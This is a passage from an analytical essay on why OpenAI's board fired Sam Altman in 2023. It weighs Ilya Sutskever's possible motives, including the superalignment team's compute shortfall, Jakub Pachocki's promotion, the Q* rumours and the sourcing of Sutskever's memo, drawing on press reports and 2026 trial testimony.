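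OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests, and one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned, he complained publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

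It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that it owed 20 units over four years. It could have supplied five units a year, or one or two a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Supplying very little in the first ten months would have broken the promise if OpenAI had to supply equal amounts each year, but not if it could leave most of the computing power until the fourth year.

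The announcement is also ambiguous about who would get the computing power. OpenAI first dedicated the 20 percent to "this effort", right after mentioning the new team. Later it dedicated the same share to solving superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, relevant work elsewhere in the company would count too. The 20 percent also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips, falling to 10 percent if capacity doubled.

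The refusals still look bad. OpenAI had publicly called the problem critical to its mission, and it could have granted requests for more compute while the team was still far below any ordinary reading of 20 percent. But the evidence that the team got much less than people had been led to expect is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke a contract.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to The Blaze, Altman replied to Leike's posts that "he's right we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. In a joint reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing, which Kahn read as a shift away from theoretical work on more powerful future systems. That is a defensible approach to safety research, but in the passages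 those articles quote, neither man explains what had happened to the 20 percent.

Kahn's sources were close to a team that wanted more chips, so they had a reason to complain, but they also risked their jobs or equity by talking. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it, though Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The sources' agreement on the central fact makes it fairly credible.

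How much the shortage could have motivated Sutskever depends on when it began. Five sources told Kahn that the problems got worse after the November 2023 fight over Altman's dismissal. Another disagreed with this emphasis and said they had plagued the team from the beginning. If most of the refusals came after November, they cannot have helped cause the firing and may partly have resulted from it. Even if the trouble started immediately, Sutskever voted only about four months into the four-year promise.

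It is also unclear how much of this was Altman's doing. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Kahn's sources said that others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the executive with whom Sutskever had been discussing Altman's removal. OpenAI's research and product divisions were competing for the same chips, and Murati, as chief technology officer, had reasons of her own to turn a team down, so the dispute was not simply between people who cared about safety and people who supported Altman.

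Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever at Toronto, described a much simpler conflict. According to Fortune (2024), he said in June 2024 that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and that people like Altman, who cared about profits, had not. Hinton knows Sutskever well, but he never worked at OpenAI, and he gave this opinion after the team had collapsed.

Testimony at the 2026 trial supports part of this account but does not settle the question of the 20 percent. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, told the jury that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team and the superalignment team did. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed large amounts of computing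 power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. The superalignment plan, however, did need a great deal of computing power.

### Whether the post gave him more influence

In April 2023, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) introduced Sutskever as the person who "leads research at OpenAI". Three months later, the company announced that superalignment was his "core research focus". He kept his title and gained a team, so his formal role had not shrunk.

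The post did make him the public face of what OpenAI called one of the most important unsolved technical problems of the time, and it gave him a claim on a fifth of the company's existing computing power. Kahn's sources said that he was the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share of chips, and that the team lost this influence when he stopped working at OpenAI after November. The team would not have had to rely on his personal standing if OpenAI's leaders had treated the 20 percent as a firm commitment.

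The post was also far from OpenAI's main business. The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI dissolved it. It worked on systems that did not yet exist, and OpenAI kept it separate from the people who made current products safer. The next large model would bring in money, attract staff and need most of the chips. Whoever directed that model would have more influence over OpenAI in the following year than someone preparing for 2027.

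Accounts differ on how far Sutskever had moved away from the main models. By Hao's account, Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, which left the other half for making AI more capable. Heaven wrote a few months later that Sutskever was no longer focusing on the next generation of models. He may have withdrawn gradually, or Heaven may have been describing his priorities rather than how he divided his time. Either way, he was less involved in the autumn than he had been in April.

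Sutskever seems to have chosen the move to superalignment. He co-wrote the announcement and gave interviews about his reasons, and there is no good evidence that Altman pushed him into it. Heaven's interview appeared after Jakub Pachocki had risen to Sutskever's level, but OpenAI had announced the change of focus in July, before that promotion, so Sutskever did not invent it afterwards to hide a loss of influence.

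Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that the superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a company with a similar purpose, so he had both commercial and personal reasons to think so. But his answer matches what he was telling interviewers in 2023. If he believed it then, he would not have seen the superalignment post as a demotion.

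Sutskever chose to move to safety, but he could still have minded someone else taking over the rest of OpenAI's research. By giving the main models less attention, he made it easier for Altman to put another scientist in charge of them.

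## Autumn 2023: Pachocki's promotion and Sutskever's smaller role

In the autumn of 2023 Altman made the scientist Jakub Pachocki director of research. Pachocki had led research projects at OpenAI since 2017. OpenAI credits him with heading the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a group of neural networks that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019.

Two people familiar with the change told the *New York Times*, in an article that the Deccan Herald carried, that Pachocki had moved from a position below Sutskever to one alongside him. Sutskever remained chief scientist. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reports that Sutskever had been OpenAI's first research director, so Altman was giving Pachocki the title Sutskever had started with.

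While Pachocki worked under Sutskever, Sutskever could presumably settle their disagreements about the next model. Once they were equals, a disagreement had to go to someone above both of them, and ultimately to Altman, who could side with either scientist without openly overruling his chief scientist.

### Reports of lost responsibilities and a threat to quit

On the day of the firing, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) reported that Sutskever's responsibilities had been reduced a month earlier because of friction with Altman and Brockman. It did not name the responsibilities or attribute the claim to a source. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) repeated the claim in almost the same words, so it adds little confirmation.

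The reduction in Sutskever's role and Pachocki's promotion were probably the same event. If Pachocki gained equal authority over research, Sutskever lost some of his. Sutskever had chosen in July to move much of his attention to superalignment, so in October he lost some authority over work he was already doing less of. He could still have minded, because people who hand over the daily running of something often expect a say in who runs it next.

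In December, the *Times* published a fuller account based on interviews with more than 25 people, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article reported that Sutskever saw the promotion as a slight and told several directors that he might quit. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the board took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit.

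These accounts could both be true, since Sutskever may have told the directors that he might leave without meaning it as a threat, and they may have taken it as one. The lawyer's denial of a threat leaves open whether Sutskever talked about leaving. The lawyer wasn't speaking under oath, and he had good reason to play the episode down because Sutskever still worked at OpenAI under Altman, whom he had just helped to fire. The *Times*'s sources knew how the directors had interpreted Sutskever's words, which suggests that they were directors or people close to them. The independent directors also had reasons to describe an ultimatum, because Sutskever had since changed sides and left them to defend the firing.

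A threat to quit would also have been an odd ultimatum. If Sutskever had left both the company and the board, five directors would have remained, and the three independent ones could have outvoted Altman and Brockman. But they would have lost OpenAI's best-known scientist and their main source of information inside the company, so the threat could still have made them feel that they had to act quickly.

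The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets* (2023) reported that several senior executives had complained to the independent directors at around the same time, and that some had considered leaving over Altman's leadership. Even if Sutskever did say that he might quit, the promotion may not have been his only reason.

### When the promotion happened

None of the reports gives an exact day.

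| Report | Published in 2023 | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 17 November | Sutskever loses responsibilities | "A month ago" |
| Deccan Herald | 18 November | Pachocki becomes director of research | "In recent weeks" |
| Honolulu Star-Advertiser | 9 December | Altman raises a researcher to Sutskever's level | October |
| *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets* | 24 December | Sutskever is upset about the promotion | Early fall |
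| *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets* | 24 December | Sutskever recommends firing Altman | Early October |

The first days of October are the best fit for Pachocki's promotion. Autumn began on 23 September that year, so this timing would be consistent with both the *Times* and the *Journal*, and Sutskever could have gone to the directors within days of the promotion.

Taken literally, Bloomberg's "a month ago" puts the loss of responsibilities at about 17 October. By then, according to the *Journal*, Sutskever had already recommended that the board fire Altman, so the loss could not have prompted the recommendation. But Bloomberg wrote that Sutskever appealed to the board "later", after the loss, so its reporters were probably rounding. Altman may also have told the two scientists about the change some time before others at OpenAI heard of it.

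The order of events matters a great deal for the rivalry explanation, and the dates are approximate and come from unnamed sources. The promotion probably came first, but nobody has produced a dated announcement that would settle the question.

### What Altman told the two scientists

Sutskever complained more about what Altman had said than about Pachocki's new title. The Altman memo has a section on the episode, under a heading that describes it as involving "Sam lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy read out the heading at the deposition and asked what the lie had been. Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

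The section on Pachocki seems to have taken up a large part of Sutskever's memo. Eddy's page references put its start on page 21 of 52 and the start of the next section she asked about on page 37, which would make it about sixteen pages long, nearly a third of the memo. This is a rough measure, because she may have skipped a section and screenshots take up a lot of room, but it is hard to believe that the episode was a minor matter to him. An accusation about the deployment safety board, which concerned Murati and not his own position, came much earlier in the memo.

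The heading also mentions "joint work with Greg and Jakub". It is unclear what Sutskever meant by this, but it connects Brockman to the dispute. Bloomberg also reported friction between Sutskever and Brockman.

*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* has a fuller version of the same complaint, from people familiar with the matter. Sutskever told other directors that Altman had long set employees against each other or promised the same resources and responsibilities to two executives at once, and that the promotion was an example. By the *Journal*'s dates, Sutskever said this about a month and a half before the firing, so he did not invent the complaint for the lawsuit two years later.

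Whether Altman lied depends on when he made his promises. Suppose he told Sutskever in June that Sutskever would set the direction of research, changed his mind over the summer, and offered the role to Pachocki in September. Sutskever would have had a right to know, but chief executives are allowed to change their minds. If Altman instead gave both men the same assurance in the same month, he misled at least one of them.

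Altman's account of his management fits the first possibility. He has said that he runs OpenAI in a "dynamic" way, sometimes giving people leadership roles temporarily and later hiring others for the job. A scientist who did not know that his role was temporary could easily have seen this as a broken promise. Keach Hagey's reporting fits the second possibility better. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI lost months of productivity because of Altman's promises to the two scientists, which suggests that both men believed for months that they were in charge. thezvi is a firm critic of Altman and thinks the board was right to fire him, but the detail comes from Hagey.

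Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had considered the conflicting statements lies. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment and said she would shut it down. Eddy moved on, so Sutskever never explained why he had called this a lie rather than a change of plan.

According to Dupré, the jury at the 2026 trial heard Murati's testimony that Altman had told her something untrue about the safety review of a new model. That makes Sutskever's charge of dishonesty more believable. But Murati did not witness Altman's conversation with Pachocki, so her testimony cannot show what Altman said in it, though Pachocki's could.

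### Kevin Scott's explanation

Two days after the firing, at 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues a different explanation of Sutskever's motives. He addressed the email to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with Satya Nadella and three others as recipients. Scott wrote that "our best understanding" was that Sutskever and Altman had increasingly been falling out over several things. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the email, which came out in *Musk v. Altman*.

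The first issue was that Research and Applied, OpenAI's two main technical divisions, were competing for GPUs. Research trained new models, while Applied built and ran products such as ChatGPT. A GPU running ChatGPT could not train a new model at the same time. As ChatGPT became more popular, Applied needed more GPUs just to keep it running, and researchers had to wait. Altman was ultimately responsible for dividing the supply. According to *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, he moved computing power between teams with little warning.

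Sutskever had reason to want more chips for research, both because he was chief scientist and because his superalignment team was counting on a large share of them. A complaint from him about chips could therefore have been about safety, his own influence, or wanting better models sooner. Pachocki might well have shared the complaint, since he worked in Research too.

Altman was meanwhile looking for a way to ease the shortage of chips. He wanted to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a company that would compete with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Bloomberg. He met investors in the region in September. Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked that he was using OpenAI's name to raise the money, and worried that the new businesses might not be governed as OpenAI was. The directors were also concerned that he was not telling them everything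 about the plan, according to three people who spoke to the *Times*.

Scott also wrote that Pachocki, newly promoted, was solving a problem on which Sutskever had made little progress, and that Sutskever had taken this badly. If that is true, it would have hurt Sutskever more than a change of title, because his reputation came from research results and a man who had worked for him was now getting the result he had wanted.

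Scott would have seen the competing demands for chips himself, because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. He was in a much worse position to know how Sutskever felt about Pachocki, and nothing suggests that he had asked Sutskever.

Scott had also had less than two days to find out why the board fired Altman. On Friday Murati called him minutes before the announcement, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and when Nadella asked her about the board's reasons, she had no answers. By Sunday morning Scott had a detailed theory. Some of it could have come from the newspapers, since Bloomberg had reported Sutskever's reduced responsibilities on Friday and the *Times* had reported Pachocki's promotion on Saturday. Altman's side could also have been a source. Shortly after the firing, Altman had guessed in a call with Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that the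 cause was either a quarrel with Helen Toner or Sutskever's complaints. Nadella spoke to Altman on Saturday and suggested that he join Microsoft. Pachocki, who had quit on Friday night, was another possible source.

By the time Scott wrote, Microsoft was backing Altman. Neither chips nor jealousy involved lying, the reason the board had given publicly when it said Altman had not been "consistently candid". Scott's explanation made the firing look like a personal quarrel and made it easier to argue that Altman should come back. Scott probably believed it, because he was writing privately to colleagues who needed to understand what had happened, and he had little to gain by misleading them. But he could have been repeating in good faith what Altman's friends were telling him.

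The email is therefore fairly good evidence of tension over chips. On Sutskever's jealousy, it is mainly useful as evidence that people close to Altman were giving this explanation within two days. It adds one new fact to the press reports, Pachocki's research progress, which may well have been real. Scott would have had reason to follow that progress closely, since Microsoft was paying for much of it.

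### Q* and "What did Ilya see?"

A more dramatic theory spread after Altman returned. On 23 November, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn about a new AI that could threaten humanity. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* that, after Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged in an internal email that it had a project called Q*, pronounced "Q star". Some employees thought it might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI.

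Q* reportedly did very well on basic mathematics tests. This interested people because ChatGPT worked by predicting likely text, and a plausible-sounding answer to a mathematics problem is often wrong. A system that reliably got the answers right might be reasoning its way to them. The result was promising, but the reported abilities were far from anything that could endanger humanity.

Late that day the investor Marc Andreessen asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk replied that something had scared Sutskever enough that he wanted to fire Altman. People who follow AI kept repeating the question, according to Fortune (2024). Neither Andreessen nor Musk offered inside information. Andreessen had made fun of people who fear AI, so he may not have been entirely serious, and Musk had a competing AI company.

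The theory that a particular discovery had frightened Sutskever into acting had some basis. He believed that superintelligence might come soon and might be catastrophic, and the board's vague statement had left people to find their own explanation. A person with direct knowledge also told Bloomberg that Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop AI, how to sell it and how to reduce its harms. But those were policy disagreements that could have gone on for months, and they don't show that there was such a discovery.

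The dates make this unlikely. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Journal*, the case he made to other directors in early October consisted of about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives over the years. If Sutskever had just seen an AI system he thought might threaten humanity, he would surely have put it near the top of the list. The parts of the memo that lawyers read out at his deposition concern lying and mismanagement.

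OpenAI also told employees the morning after the firing that the decision had nothing to do with its "safety or security/privacy practice", according to the Deccan Herald. Management badly needed to reassure staff and customers that weekend, so this denial is weaker evidence than the dates. Adam D'Angelo's answer when Nadella asked whether there had been anything nefarious is weaker still. D'Angelo said no, but a research result can be frightening without any wrongdoing.

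Sutskever's later conduct also suggests that he did not think Altman was rushing ahead with a newly discovered danger. He called for Altman's return within three days of the firing. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", as Fortune reported. People are usually polite when they leave a company, particularly one in which they own shares, but he could have been polite without making a prediction about safety.

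If Q* was the work on which Scott said Pachocki was making progress, it would have given Sutskever a reason for envy as well as fear. That is only a guess, and the project could support two opposite accounts of his motives.

### How well rivalry fits the dates

The four directors who later fired Altman had had enough votes to do so since 23 March, but Sutskever seems to have waited until early October to recommend firing him to the others. If Altman promoted Pachocki just before that, the promotion is the most obvious reason why Sutskever stopped waiting.

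Sutskever might have gone to the directors in October even if Pachocki had not been promoted. Altman's meetings about the chip venture had worried the directors in September, and other executives were bringing them complaints similar to Sutskever's. He may have acted because he could see that they were ready to listen, though the promotion could also have influenced him.

The promotion could also have pushed Sutskever to act out of distrust rather than jealousy. He already thought that Altman told different people different things, and this was a new example that he had experienced himself. Most of what he knew about the other episodes came from Murati. If Altman had told him frankly in the summer that Pachocki was going to run research, a distrustful Sutskever would have had much less to complain about, while one with wounded pride would have been just as angry. Nobody asked him in the published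 testimony how he would have reacted, and he may not know.

The promotion cannot explain Sutskever's doubt, which by his estimate began around November 2022, almost a year earlier. One way to defend the rivalry explanation is to reject that estimate and accept the later date from Hagey's reporting. Even then, the trouble started before the promotion, because OpenAI had already lost months of work to the dispute over research.

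The other possibility is that the rivalry was older than the promotion. Pachocki led GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained by November 2022, so Sutskever could have felt overtaken long before Altman changed anyone's title. The dates do not rule this out, but the press reports of his resentment all concern the autumn of 2023, and his older complaints about Altman, over the 2017 negotiations and Dario Amodei, have nothing to do with Pachocki.

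## October and November 2023: talks with the directors and the memos

Sutskever took his complaints about Altman to Helen Toner, one of the three independent directors. According to Fortune (2026), Toner said in video testimony at the 2026 trial that his confiding in her was a starting point for the decision to fire Altman. His approach to her was unusual, since the two had seldom talked that year. Keach Hagey wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Sutskever was hesitant on the phone and hinted that Toner should talk more to Mira Murati.

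The *Journal* reported that Sutskever was recommending Altman's dismissal by early October, which would mean the talks, the memos and the vote took about six weeks. He told Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley that he thought Altman lied to his executives, undermined them and set them against one another, and they told him this concerned them. He put together the Altman memo after the directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

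So the directors had already heard the accusation and taken it seriously before they read the memo. They wanted the memo to support the case Sutskever had made to them in person. Any flaws in the memo matter a great deal in judging whether the accusation was true, but somewhat less in explaining why the directors voted as they did.

At the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever whether he had wanted the directors to act. Sutskever said he had wanted them to be aware of Altman's conduct, but he also thought action was appropriate. Molo asked what action, and Sutskever answered, "Termination." The board had milder options, such as a formal warning or an investigation by outside lawyers, but by the time of the memos Sutskever seems to have thought that Altman would not change.

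### What the directors already knew

The independent directors had their own grievances. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists several. Altman had overstated the case when he claimed that the deployment safety board (DSB) had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and he had not told the directors that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share in its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

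The directors could judge these incidents for themselves, but they knew much less about how Altman treated his executives. Sutskever and Murati told them that executives had the same trouble with him. If the executives had found him straightforward, the directors might have thought he was just busy and careless about board business.

Toner testified that what the two executives said had materially advanced the board's own concerns, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The directors complained of "a pattern of behavior" by Altman that included a lack of honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. Toner said that there was no single cause, Fortune reported.

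### Keeping the memos from Altman

Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors. He told Molo that he had left out the rest of the board because he was having these discussions only with them. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

This was a reasonable fear, since Altman needed to win back only one of the four directors to keep his job.

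Sutskever also used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak. When Molo asked what he had thought would happen if they did, he called his worry "a generalized concern". He probably showed the finished memo to Murati, though he had no definite memory of doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it.

Because of the secrecy, Altman had no chance to answer the accusations, some of which he might have been able to explain. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said that it had not occurred to him. Speaking to them would have carried some risk that one of them would tell Altman, but Sutskever did not give that as his reason.

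Much less has come out about the Brockman memo. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote it and that his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that Musk's side had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's side had never asked for it. The memo probably covers Murati's complaint that Brockman went around her to Altman, since she was Sutskever's main source for the other memo.

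Sutskever's second memo, against Brockman, is surprising because the two had been close. Brockman testified that they had been "joined at the hip" until the firing, according to WIRED, and in 2017 they had written to Musk and Altman together. Sutskever would have had less reason to turn on such an old ally if he had only wanted to undo Jakub Pachocki's promotion. But he may still have had a personal grievance, since Bloomberg had reported that friction with Brockman was part of the reason he lost responsibilities.

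### The charges in the Altman memo

On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He said at the deposition that he had been pretty careful about what he included and had wanted to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. Eddy asked him about several of these, and her page references show roughly where each appeared.

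| Page | Charge | Sutskever's source | Who else might have known |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2 | Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating Brad Lightcap | Lightcap, an OpenAI executive |
| 2 | The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| 4 | Altman lied to Murati about a lawyer's view of a safety review | Murati, with her screenshots | Jason Kwon, the lawyer |
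| 14 | Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Daniela Amodei |
| 14 | Altman took no firm position on Dario Amodei's demands | Unclear, though the dispute involved Sutskever | Dario Amodei, Brockman |
| 21 | Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | Partly his own experience | Pachocki |
| 37 | Altman retaliated subtly against Murati for her feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between them |

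Sutskever wrote that Altman had managed Y Combinator badly by "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". This could have been one of the most damaging charges, because it would have shown Altman behaving the same way in an earlier job. But it was third-hand at best when it reached the directors, since Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never spoke to Lightcap himself.

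Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, gave a different account. He wrote publicly in May 2024 that the firm had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham had picked Altman to run Y Combinator and had reason to be kind to him, but he was in a much better position to know what happened than Murati or Sutskever. This is therefore probably the weakest charge against Altman that Eddy went through.

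The remark about Stripe was also hearsay, and it had no bearing on Altman's honesty even if it was true. Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it. His decision to include it suggests that he was not very strict about what belonged in the memo.

The charge of retaliation was better documented. The relevant pages included Murati's written review of Altman and, a few pages later, a screenshot of texts between Altman and Brockman. Hagey reported that after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, he brought Yoon, OpenAI's head of human resources, to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until Murati told him that she did not plan to share the feedback with the board. A chief executive on bad terms with a subordinate might want a witness for innocent reasons. But if Altman was trying to keep Murati from talking to the board, it was a serious matter, because the board could not supervise him without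 hearing from people like her. Yoon might have known his reason, but Sutskever did not ask her.

Murati had for some time been complaining that she was being undermined. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos. She asked him to raise his concerns with her directly so that she didn't hear them from others. She also objected that OpenAI's main goal had become $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

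This document makes it very unlikely that Murati invented her complaints in 2023 to help Sutskever. It dates from a few weeks before the time when he estimates he was already considering Altman's removal, so her unhappiness may have contributed to his from the beginning.

The passages Field quotes contain no accusation that Altman lied, though. The closest is Murati's complaint that he often gave her two conflicting messages at once, saying that some person or project was failing but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. A frustrated colleague could take that as dishonesty or as thinking aloud. Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her.

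Murati had also proposed remedies, namely that Altman inform himself before criticizing and use official channels when he wanted changes. Sutskever took many of his facts from her but drew a much harsher conclusion than she did.

### The GPT-4 Turbo safety review

Later testimony has supported Sutskever's charge about the safety review more than any of his others. The review concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Sutskever put the episode under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB.

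When Eddy questioned Sutskever about it, he could add almost nothing from his own knowledge. All the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said that at the time he had thought he knew, but in hindsight he had not.

Murati herself later testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She then checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

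Murati's account is much better evidence than the memo, because she heard both men herself. She was also no longer on the side of those who had fired Altman, having criticized the board's decision and signed the letter asking for his return. She now runs a competitor to OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but she gave Sutskever essentially the same account of this episode in 2023, before that company existed.

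This still does not quite prove that Altman lied, because Murati knew what he and Kwon had each told her but not what Kwon had told Altman. Kwon may have told Altman that the rules probably did not require a review, then given Murati a more cautious answer when she asked him formally. In that case, Altman could have repeated the first answer in good faith. If Kwon had never said that, Altman had made up a legal opinion. Only Kwon and Altman would know which was true, and Sutskever could have asked Kwon.

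In both this dispute and the earlier one over GPT-4, Altman reportedly described a safety approval in terms that a colleague checked and found to be wrong. Toner found the earlier discrepancy and Murati the later one. The repetition looks worse for Altman because two such mistakes are harder to put down to chance than one.

Sutskever classed this episode as lying, so it does not prove that fear about AI safety lay behind the firing. If he had been mainly worried about the model itself, he would surely have found out whether it had gone through the review. At the trial he connected dishonesty to safety more generally. According to WIRED, he said that an environment in which executives lack correct information does not help anyone reach "any grand goal". Reuters reported that this included the creation of safe AGI. He may well have thought so in 2023. By this reasoning, a safe outcome depends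 on an honest chief executive, whether or not Altman was reckless with any particular model.

### How much depended on Murati

Sutskever's case, like Toner's, relied on many small incidents. He thought that together they showed a pattern, even if each could have an innocent explanation. That reasoning can be sound, but it depends on whether the incidents come from separate sources.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose a director thinks each of ten incidents is twice as likely if Altman habitually misled people as if he did not. If ten unrelated witnesses report one incident each, the ten reports together are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if he habitually misled people. Now suppose one executive reports all ten, and there is a one in ten chance she would have made the same complaints about an honest but disorganized boss. Her reports are then at most ten times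 as likely if Altman habitually misled people.

The Altman memo was closer to the second case because it relied heavily on Murati. She was also talking to the directors, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman, according to Field. The directors therefore heard from Murati directly and again through Sutskever's memo. They probably recognized much of the memo's material as hers, but they could easily have felt that two senior executives had independently confirmed the same thing.

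Murati was not the only source for the case against Altman. Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had told him about Pachocki's role, and the directors had dealt with Altman themselves over the DSB and the Startup Fund. Some of the screenshots also showed texts between Altman and Brockman, which were the two men's own words rather than Murati's opinion. Sutskever thought he had got these texts from Murati but was not sure.

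In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew, the research executive, and Nick Ryder, a colleague. He listed another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness. This makes the lack of checking look a little better, since the memo was partly a set of leads for the directors to follow. But Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder about these matters.

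The directors had reason not to hold interviews, because anyone else who learned of the plan might have told Altman. They could have hired outside lawyers to conduct the interviews confidentially, or confronted Altman with two or three of the best-documented incidents and compared his answers with what Kwon or Pachocki said. Either would have taken time, and confronting Altman would have given him a chance to save his job.

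Eddy asked Sutskever whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake. He did not quite say yes, but called such knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation" and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". His financial ties to OpenAI gave him some reason to please its lawyer. Still, his answer is sensible, and it is unflattering to him because checking the memo had been partly his job.

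Sutskever regretted how he had come to believe the accusation, but he did not withdraw it. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety review dispute, he said that he had not.

### Replies from Altman and OpenAI

Murati has confirmed the other main accusations in general terms. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always". She answered yes when asked whether Altman had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another. The lawyers chose those words, which closely match Sutskever's first page, so her answers are little guide to how often it happened or how much harm it did.

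Altman denied being dishonest when he testified the following week. Molo asked him whether he misled people in business, and he replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo said this did not answer the question and asked again. "I do not think so," Altman said, according to the German broadcaster DW. His answer leaves open the possibility that he misled someone unintentionally, which is presumably how he would explain the conflict with Kwon's account. When The Verge asked him earlier why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the board, Peters reports.

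Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said that Altman was not trustworthy, though several of them may have been relying on one another, as Sutskever had relied on Murati.

At the deposition, OpenAI responded to the memo mostly by attacking its sourcing. Eddy went through it page by page, asking who had told Sutskever each thing and whether he had checked it. This was effective because it made the case against Altman look careless without OpenAI having to prove any charge false. But the defence was limited, because showing that Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon does not show that Altman had reported Kwon's opinion correctly.

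Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors, according to WIRED. Taylor joined the board only after the firing, so he could not say how Altman had treated its earlier members. Altman would also have had strong reason to be more careful with the next board after being fired over a lack of candour.

### Toner's paper and the Slack theory

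Sutskever was also willing to see Toner removed from the board, either while he was talking with her about removing Altman or shortly before. In October 2023 Toner published a co-written paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman was angry and wanted her off the board.

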